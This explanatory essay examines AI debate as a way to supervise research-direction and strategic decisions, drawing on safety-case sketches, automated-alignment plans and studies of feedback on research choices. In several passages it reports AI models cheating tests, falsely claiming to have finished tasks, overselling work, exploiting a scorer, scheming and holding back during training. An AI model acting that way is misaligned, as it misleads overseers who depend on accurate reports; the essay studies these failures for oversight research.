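# AI debate as supervision for research-direction and strategic decisions

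## What AI debate is and which research decisions it would judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers now count it among the methods of scalable oversight, the study of how to give AI systems accurate feedback when human judges have limited skill and time.

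Most work on debate concerns questions that already have an answer, such as whether a proof holds or what happened in a story. But a laboratory also has to decide which questions to study, and as AI systems take over more of the research, they will propose and argue for research directions too. It is much less clear whether debate could help people supervise these decisions. Much depends on what the debaters are asked to argue about.

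### The procedure of 2018

Irving and colleagues start from the ways a person can teach a machine. If a person can demonstrate a task, a model can learn it by imitation. If a person cannot perform a task but can recognise when it is done well, as with a robot's backflip, the person's ratings can serve as the training signal. On harder tasks, even ratings are unreliable, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may the criticisms of those criticisms. Debate continues this chain of criticism until the disagreement comes down to something the person can judge.

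In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to prefer the agent that said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training pushes each agent to raise its chance of winning.

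"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's proposal would have chosen Bali without knowing about the passport problem, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. So the debate ends only when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind.

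The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one path down it. If both agents are strong, each steers towards the branch where the other is weakest, so the path they take is evidence about the whole tree. This requires a strict rule against changing one's answer. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii, she loses, since a well-trained agent should have opened with its best answer. The rule fits research planning poorly, because a good meeting often ends with an option that nobody had in mind at the start.

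Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing its strategy. An analogy with complexity theory supports this hope for idealised judges and debaters. The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the agents reveal. For example, they note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

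### Training a model and informing a decision

In the 2018 proposal, debate is a training method. After training, the system can stop after the second step and give its answer without a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI research. It outlines the argument a developer might one day make that an AI research agent will not sabotage the work of the company that uses it. The developer trains the agent through debate until it is mostly honest. One copy, which can answer questions but cannot run code, then helps the developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. The direction they choose therefore need not be debated, because they are taking advice from a model whose honesty comes, if training went well, from many earlier debates about other things.

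Buhl and colleagues limit the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, and exclude questions that involve value judgements. They also assume a low-stakes setting, where a small number of wrong answers can do only a small amount of damage. This assumption suits a question such as how to cache context in a piece of software, one of their examples, better than a choice that commits most of a laboratory's compute for a year, where a single wrong decision may do a lot of damage.

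Debate can also inform a single decision directly. The overseer, meaning the person or body responsible for the decision, stages a debate on the options, reads it or has a judge read it, and then decides. This requires neither a reward nor a declared winner. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) asked their judges for probabilities, so a judge who learned little from a confusing debate could report low confidence. They argue that debate remains useful for oversight even when it leaves some questions open, provided that debaters cannot manipulate the judge into being confidently wrong. An overseer who receives a probability of 55 per cent learns that the debate has not settled the matter and can look for other evidence.

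A judge's systematic bias does the most harm when debate is used for training, because the model learns to satisfy the bias and keeps doing so in every later answer. When debate only informs a decision, the same bias distorts just that one. However, the argument for honesty at equilibrium applies to agents trained on the game, so it does not show that two ordinary models told to take sides will be honest. In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may even agree, so the rules do not require either of them to deceive. But a laboratory that wants to hear the best case for each of two options has to assign the sides, and one debater may then have to defend an option it would have rejected.

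### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and research taste

How much debate helps depends on the kind of task. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a post, separates two sources of fuzziness: the goal may be unclear, or it may be hard to check whether the goal has been achieved. Research decisions often have both problems.

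A fuzzy task isn't necessarily hard to supervise. Few people could specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people judge such pictures well, and a model can learn from their judgements. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. They count steering a body of research and dividing resources between its directions among the hard-to-supervise tasks in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

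A research-direction decision determines which question, agenda or method gets people, money and compute. A strategic decision commits an organisation to a wider course of action, such as releasing a model, publishing a dangerous technique or holding back a training run until some safety work is done, and its success depends partly on how competitors and governments respond. Both require judgement that researchers find hard to explain, and for research directions they call this judgement taste. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), defines research taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems to work on. He thinks it is slow to acquire because a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few such tests a year. Other researchers use the word for every judgement call in a project. Here, it means skill at predicting which research will prove worth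 doing.

Research taste is also roughly where the abilities of current AI systems end. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Leike divided the work of an automated alignment researcher into implementing and running experiments, and working out which experiments to run. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement when choosing goals. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, though Anthropic is unlikely to have invented a weakness. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that a good part of a year's work on scalable oversight had brought little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and that research taste might become a bottleneck. He did not think this was fatal, partly because decisions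 of taste take up only a small fraction of his team's research time. Those decisions may still determine much of the value of the rest of that time.

### Three questions about one budget

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed compute budget for the coming year and must choose between two agendas. Agenda A would build interpretability tools, which let researchers look inside a model. In its introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, 80,000 Hours describes the field as a project to figure out why AI models do what they do and how they do it. Agenda B would develop methods for training models to be honest, so that they accurately report what they know and what they have done. The laboratory could put at least three questions to a pair of debaters.

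It could ask whether a result is correct. For example, a pilot study for agenda B might report that new training data nearly eliminated a certain kind of deception. A debater who suspects a mistake can point to the line in the data, code or transcripts where it occurs. The question is still only partly crisp, because even if the records confirm that the measured rate of deception fell, it takes interpretation to decide whether the model became more honest or merely better at passing the test. Conceptual results are even harder to evaluate. Joe Carlsmith observes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that humans evaluate them mainly by thinking about them, and that this is a comparatively weak method.

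A debate could instead be about whether a project is worth doing. Agenda B might not be worth pursuing even if every result in the pilot study is correct, perhaps because the effect will vanish in larger models or because another laboratory is about to publish the same method. To decide, the judge needs a forecast of what the project will find, a view of what would happen without it, and a standard for valuing the outcome, none of which are in the code or logs.

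Or it could ask how to divide the budget. This is harder than judging each agenda in turn, because the value of the next unit of compute for A depends on how much A already has and on what B will cover. Two promising agendas may also share an assumption. If it is false, both fail, so funding both improves safety less than it appears to. Bowkis and colleagues therefore treat the breadth of the whole body of research as something to assess alongside the merit of each direction. Debate has particular trouble here because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one agent could summarise all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. They say this works when the considerations combine by an operation as simple as addition, but they do not know whether it works in general. The division also depends on how much the laboratory cares about lies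 that models tell now compared with dangers from later, stronger models. Buhl and colleagues exclude such value judgements from their scheme.

### A debate between agenda A and agenda B

Suppose the laboratory stages the debate anyway. The debater for A opens by arguing that nobody can trust a test of honesty if the model recognises that it is being tested. It cites Leike's account of how his team found early signs of this evaluation awareness in its models and used white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, to estimate how much difference it made. For Claude Opus 4.5, the team removed a training dataset that had caused much of the awareness, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. The debater concludes that, without white-box methods, researchers pursuing agenda B would be training against a measurement they cannot trust.

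The debater for B cites the same post in reply. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness played a fairly minor part, and he says the most important lesson is that simple interventions work very well. His team made some training data to address one family of harmful behaviour in AI agents, and the rate of that behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The debater adds that dishonesty is a problem now. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that current systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not.

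A's debater has a good reply. According to Greenblatt, the trouble appears mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. On those tasks, a training method for honesty would lack a reliable signal. B's debater can respond that interpretability has no reliable signal there either.

A judge can settle some of this. If the debater for A claimed that interpretability tools had found the offending dataset, the opponent could point out that Leike credits white-box methods only with estimating the effect of evaluation awareness and does not say how his team found the data. The judge could see the exaggeration from a short quotation, without any expertise.

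The judge cannot check the points that decide the choice, such as whether agenda A's tools will still work on models two years from now, or whether honesty trained on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that nobody can check. Better measurement would not solve this, at least not soon. Bowkis and colleagues class both honesty evaluations and white-box probes as proxies, measurable stand-ins for the property that matters, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. The debaters can therefore also disagree about how well each proxy tracks that property, without the judge being able to show that either is wrong. And if the laboratory funds agenda B, a year later it will know roughly what B produced, but almost nothing about what A would have produced with the same compute.

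## Debate in plans to automate alignment research

If AI systems did the research, choices like the one between agendas A and B would come up far more often, and people would understand the options less well. Several researchers still plan to automate alignment research because they doubt that people alone can solve alignment before much stronger AI systems arrive. Every such plan needs a way to tell good research from bad, and debate is one candidate.

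### Leike's minimal viable product and Carlsmith's order of work

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that researchers could build what he called a minimal viable product, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its stronger successors. Researchers would not need to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, and the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Leike saw more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and such a system would let a laboratory do more research by using more computing power.

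The proposal depends on evaluation being easier than invention. Leike found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of one, so a person might ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. If people can recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from AI they trust, training on human feedback might be enough to produce the system. Leike pointed out that if they cannot, good proposals from human researchers will also go unused. Debate could supply the help, although Leike's example was recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Judging ideas this way takes research taste, and his evidence that people can do it was his own experience.

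A year later OpenAI turned the idea into a programme. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to align superintelligence within four years. The team planned to first build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Carlsmith defends the same route in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, arguing that building an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher, which would then speed up the remaining work. People could keep control at that point by reviewing the research as it appears and stepping in when they see a problem.

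Carlsmith would automate alignment research in order of how well people can check it. The easiest work to check aims to improve a number, such as how often a model can be jailbroken, meaning prompted in a way that gets around its safety training. Next is what he calls normal science, where researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or which experiment to run next. These questions are fuzzy, but he thinks scientists have a fairly strong record on them because they keep correcting their mistakes through experiments and mathematical proof. Conceptual research is last because it is the hardest to check. Before anyone relied on AI for it, automated empirical researchers would do a huge amount of work testing and improving evaluation methods, including debate.

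In this plan, debate is one of several ways to strengthen human evaluation, including splitting an evaluation into smaller tasks and writing down its principles for a model to follow. People would judge the first debates, and models trained to imitate their verdicts could later take over. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can extend human evaluation very far. He finds it hard to see how average crowdworkers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small pieces and they could listen to AI systems debate the relevant considerations.

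The plan requires less than that, since the research need only match the work of top human experts. But someone who reviews a colleague's work usually knows that the colleague is trying to do good research and not merely to please the reviewer. This is harder to know about an AI author, so the reviewer has to rely more on the work itself. Carlsmith would partly compensate by studying how models behave as tasks become harder to check and by examining their internals for signs of deception. He also notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it is unclear whose judgement the automated researcher should match. Two research directors who disagree about agendas A and B would also disagree about whose judgement to use.

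### A safety case that depends on debate

Buhl and colleagues give debate much more to do. Their strategy for an honest AI research agent has four steps:

1. The developer limits what the system can damage. Besides the copy that advises developers, a second copy does research in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time in place of one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre.
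2. The developer trains the model through debate, under rules meant to make honesty the best strategy for both sides.
3. The developer gathers evidence that the model did not hold back in training. A model might, for instance, never try a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from people, so that training never reinforces it.
4. Debate continues after deployment, on questions such as whether an answer is true or whether an action is the right next step for the research. The developer regularly retrains the model on the verdicts. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

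The developer must then show that the model has learned to play the game well, that a model playing well gives mostly honest answers, that the error rate stays low during deployment, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

For this last claim, Buhl and colleagues borrow a definition of low stakes from Paul Christiano, one of debate's inventors. Let ρ be the largest loss that any single decision can cause, and k the delay before retraining. Stakes are low if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T steps stays within a bound proportional to ρk√T, so the average loss per step shrinks as T grows. But debate gives an imperfect signal. If the model is wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound gains a term proportional to ρε′T. This term grows linearly with T, so the average loss no longer shrinks towards zero.

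For research directions, the difficulty is ρ. Debate can keep k short because a judge can reward a proposal when the debate ends, without waiting years for the research results. But debate doesn't reduce the harm from acting on a bad proposal, and a laboratory may already have committed its compute to one before the next retraining.

Buhl and colleagues work out their argument only for the copy in the data centre. The copy that advises on priorities would need a separate argument, which would have to address misleading advice and researchers who rely on it too much. They also warn that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, and that research taste and plans may be hard to defend by deduction. Debate would then cover fewer questions, which worries them less than false claims that a debater can defend convincingly.

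They do not think anyone could make this safety case persuasive with current techniques. Nobody yet knows how to show that a model did not hold back in training, and they expect that getting good judgements from people will be among the hardest parts.

### Convincing assessments that are wrong

A year later, three of the same four researchers, including debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, joined Aleksandr Bowkis in arguing against automating alignment in the way these plans suggest. They argue that such a plan could fail even if none of the research agents are scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

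In one scenario, Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess its own successor. An overly optimistic assessment may lead the developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone notices the error, whereas in most sciences later experiments expose earlier mistakes.

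At first, people would choose the targets and research directions. Later, the agents would propose new paradigms and directions, and people would decide what to fund, much as a grant-giving body does. Steering research would become one of the main tasks left to people as the agents took over more of the thinking, but Bowkis and colleagues class it among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They support this mostly with historical cases in which whole fields refused well-supported ideas or spent great effort on unproductive ones. These cases show that scientists misjudge directions, but not how often, or whether listening to a good opponent would have helped.

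Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. The first is optimisation pressure, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. An agent trained to propose research would likewise learn which proposals its overseers tend to like, whether or not they are the best.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who noticed this could easily fix it. Other leaks are less obvious, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues.

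The third reason is that copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors tend to coincide. Ten papers suggesting that Agent N+1 is not scheming would be reassuring if they were independent, but if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they all fail. The volume of research makes such shared assumptions harder to find, and reviewers with too much to read may hurry. Finally, aligning a very advanced AI may depend on arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns drawn from vast amounts of data.

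Debate could help with some of these problems. An opponent built from a similar model may notice a mistake that a person would miss, and can direct a busy judge to the one file that matters. But if both debaters share a false assumption, neither will attack it. Training also rewards debaters for a judge's approval, so optimisation pressure applies to them too. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing debate protocols cannot yet combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

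The evidence for the five reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. This shows that current models produce misleading work under pressure. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They worry about later systems working on tasks that are harder to check.

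### What automated researchers have done so far

Automated research has gone furthest where a program can score the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Its score, called the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with the correct labels.

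Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Part of this gain may not be real progress, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets. One worked for both mathematics and code, but the other failed on code. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their implementation was partly to blame.

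Wen and colleagues also found that agents left to themselves soon crowded into a few approaches, as one would expect if copies of a model share their preferences. The team did better when each agent started from a different broad direction. Results were much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and the pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches. Further rounds of sampling, verification and debate reduced this imbalance but did not remove it. The findings about ideas written in advance come from development runs that the team did not validate at full scale, but they still count against choosing ideas by argument when a training run takes less than two hours, as it did here.

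*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any score is zero, so they could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting another. The top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems on a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

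For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not consider this comparison fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a second comparison, which bears more directly on research taste, thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. Human guidance thus seems to have added little at this stage, but people had already decided which problems mattered and which benchmarks would define success.

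Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues. When a benchmark decides whether a fix works, errors no longer go undetected because a person misjudged them, but the benchmark can still miss some. A separate check meant to reject methods that made a model less capable could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 points or more with five of them. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

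Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of research directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

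The agents completed all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, and wrote up negative results. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper on tables, called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

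A reviewing agent that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the most damaging objections were listed beside minor ones, and that the agents gave both similar weight. Debate might improve on this, since a debater does best by pressing the objection most likely to change the judge's mind, but somebody would still have to abandon the failing project. The study also doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

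Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and had already answered the question themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, they reran the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw much the same failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The result is therefore fairly good evidence about these agents in mid-2026 but weak evidence about their successors.

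### Who would rely on debate

Buhl and colleagues rely on debate the most. They expect AI systems to produce work that people cannot check directly, and a trained opponent is their main source of information about its flaws. Most of them also helped write the case against automated alignment, where they look for something better than today's debate protocols. As an alternative, they consider training agents on tasks that people can check and trusting that the skill carries over to harder ones. But someone must first find out whether it does, and they suggest scalable oversight as one way to do this, so debate or a successor might be necessary with either approach.

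Carlsmith would put off depending on debate. He hopes that automated experiments will first show which evaluation methods work, and that evidence about a model's motives will reduce how much people have to rely on its output alone. Wen and colleagues would avoid using a judge wherever they can, by finding metrics that agents can improve without exploiting them. They expect alignment researchers' main task to shift towards designing those metrics. But choosing what to measure is itself a research-direction decision, and there is no benchmark for it.

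They also question whether anyone needs research taste. They suggest that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it might be enough to try a diverse set of directions and see what works. This is practical when a trial takes 30 minutes on a single GPU, but not when a laboratory must commit most of a year's compute to agenda A or agenda B.

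## Why outcomes teach so little about research choices

A laboratory that cannot try every research direction might still learn from the ones it has tried. People learn many difficult kinds of judgement from experience, but whether thirty years of projects have made a research director a good judge depends on the feedback she got from them.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose quick decisions were often right, but they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse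 meets both conditions, but a stock trader fails the first because any public information that predicted a share's future price would already be reflected in its current price.

A scientist's expertise in one task need not extend to another. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite puts physicists and mathematicians among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those without it, but skill can also vary within a profession. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher learns within hours whether her code runs but may wait years to learn whether she chose the right agenda. Kahneman and Klein write that professionals get "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term judgements, and that the confidence they earned on short-term tasks makes them overconfident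 about them.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is plentiful, accurate and clearly tied to what the person did, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. He was always right, because his own hands were spreading the disease. Feedback on research choices is seldom that misleading, but it is late, scarce, distorted by luck and limited to the options that somebody chose.

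### Delay

Some papers attract few citations for years and then a great many. Bibliometricians call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year. They then added up how far the paper fell below the line in each year t before the peak:

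B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here ℓₜ is the height of the line and cₜ is the number of citations the paper received. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores 0, and B rises with the length of the wait and the size of the later burst. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, now a standard way to simplify data, has one of the highest scores because its citations took off only in 2002. An example closer to machine learning is the 1996 paper that introduced the lasso, a method for picking out the few variables that matter. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) counts it as a sleeping beauty.

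Extreme delays in citation are rare. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. Ke and colleagues report that most papers peak early, although they found no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A laboratory that waited five years would therefore misjudge the eventual citations of only a few papers, but those few might matter a great deal, and annual budgets don't allow a five-year wait.

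Sometimes the information doesn't exist at the time of the decision. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. For example, Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network went almost unnoticed for about thirty years, until network scientists began using it to test their algorithms. Even a reviewer with excellent taste could not have foreseen that use in 1977.

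### Small numbers

Suppose a judge picks the better of two agendas 60 per cent of the time. To tell this judge from a coin flip, with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a laboratory needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

decisions with known outcomes. At ten major decisions a year that takes about 19 years, plus the wait for the last outcomes to arrive. Two years of decisions would show very little. The judge would get 12 out of 20 right on average, but a coin has a one in four chance of doing at least as well.

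This calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent. Ten decisions that rest on one theory of how models behave provide less evidence than ten separate tests.

### Luck and execution

The laboratory may also misread the outcomes it does see. A sound agenda can fail because its best engineer left, and a poor one can succeed because a new model happened to suit it. Wen and colleagues got a poor result on a production model and could not tell how much of it came from the method and how much from their own mistakes.

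If a fifth of the verdicts are wrong in this way, at random, a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time will appear to be right only 56 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). The number of decisions needed then rises from 194 to 543, or 54 years' worth. Some people will succeed by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that such people tend to develop an illusion of skill. A director whose first two agendas happened to succeed will probably get a larger budget for the third.

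Some researchers are more hopeful about learning from mistakes in alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who argues that alignment can fail many times without disaster because progress is smooth and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, laboratories will be able to observe more of their errors, but they would still have to work out which research choice, if any, caused each one.

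### The agenda nobody ran

A perfect record of how agenda A turned out would not show whether agenda B would have done better. Hogarth and colleagues illustrate this with a personnel manager who hires only candidates with high test scores. She never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so she can't tell whether the test works. If the people she hires also get excellent mentors, their success makes the test look better than it is. Similarly, when a laboratory gives its favoured agenda the best engineers and most of the compute, the agenda's success can make the choice look better than it was.

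Early failures have a similar effect. A manager who drops a new process after a bad start collects no more evidence about it, so she never corrects a mistaken first impression. Hogarth and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. Patience and good records can reduce the other defects, but Hogarth and colleagues point out that a larger sample might not help when experience is systematically unrepresentative.

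The only way to fully compare two research options is to run both, as Chen and colleagues did when they compared short runs with and without a human idea. When one option takes a year of compute, a laboratory can at best run small pilots of both.

### Choosing by proxy

Laboratories cannot wait for outcomes, so they use proxies, and even a proxy that nobody has gamed may capture little of a project's value. If a laboratory knew the true values of 20 projects drawn from a normal distribution, it could choose the best one, which would on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If it instead chose the project with the highest score on a proxy that correlates 0.3 with true value, its choice would on average be 0.3 × 1.87, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean.

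That is better than choosing at random, but adding candidates improves it only slowly. If a model proposed a million ideas, as Leike imagined, the one with the highest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is still worse than the best of 20 chosen with perfect information. Even this result assumes that the correlation stays at 0.3 among the top scorers. The correlation weakens once people or models try to raise the score, because they find ways to do so without adding value.

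Citations favour work that other researchers can use soon. *Bias against Novelty in Science*, by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, found that novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. According to a column on VoxEU, a site for economic research, this holds for periods under five years, and novel papers are significantly more likely to be big hits only after at least nine years. The usual indicators count citations over two or three years. A researcher who optimises for these indicators should therefore join a busy field and publish quickly, and a model trained to predict citations could learn to recommend the same.

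Acceptance by a journal or conference comes sooner, but it measures what reviewers approve of. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations per article) than expected. Scientists interviewed for *Reviewers Are Blinkered by Bibliometrics* (Stephan, Veugelers and Wang, 2017) routinely said they did not dare propose bold projects, partly because funders expect a steady stream of papers in high-impact journals. An AI system rewarded for acceptance might also learn to write safer papers, much as the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested responded to criticism by narrowing their claims.

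Benchmark gains are quick and easy to measure, but they do not always generalise. Chen and colleagues found that gains generalised when their agents optimised three to five varied benchmarks, but not when they optimised only one. The methods that won on the varied benchmarks also did better in almost all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations and was not used to choose the methods. So a well-built set of proxies can remain useful under considerable optimisation. It still measures only the failures its designers thought to include, and it does not measure the variety of the agents' ideas, which stayed flat or fell slightly as scores rose.

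A developer can also survey its researchers, and Bowkis and colleagues note that it might reach a safety assessment implicitly this way. They cite a survey in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff know things that no benchmark covers, but they have had the same poor feedback as everyone else. Their ratings would also become less useful as a warning if the developer trained research agents to earn them, because training on human feedback makes the problems it does not fix much harder to see, as *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues.

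### Judges without a track record

An overseer needs to know how far to trust the verdict of a debate on agendas A and B, but such decisions are too rare to calibrate the judge on. A judge is calibrated if the options it gives a 70 per cent chance of being right are right about 70 per cent of the time. By the same statistical standard as before, detecting that a judge who always says 70 per cent is right only 60 per cent of the time would take about 172 resolved decisions. Testing whether debate helps would take even more. If debate raised accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, a laboratory would need about 356 decisions made with debate and another 356 made without it to detect the improvement.

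An overseer who hears a probability of 55 per cent therefore cannot check whether events the judge rates at 55 per cent happen about that often. The judge's confidence is a poor guide. Kahneman and Klein report that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people too sure. A skilled debater can easily supply a consistent story.

An opponent can point out flaws in the story, which is a good reason to prefer debate to a single adviser. Kahneman and Klein recommend a related exercise, the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. They value it because organisations tend to suppress doubts once they commit to a plan, and because people think of more criticisms when told that failure is certain. But a longer list of criticisms does not guarantee a better choice.

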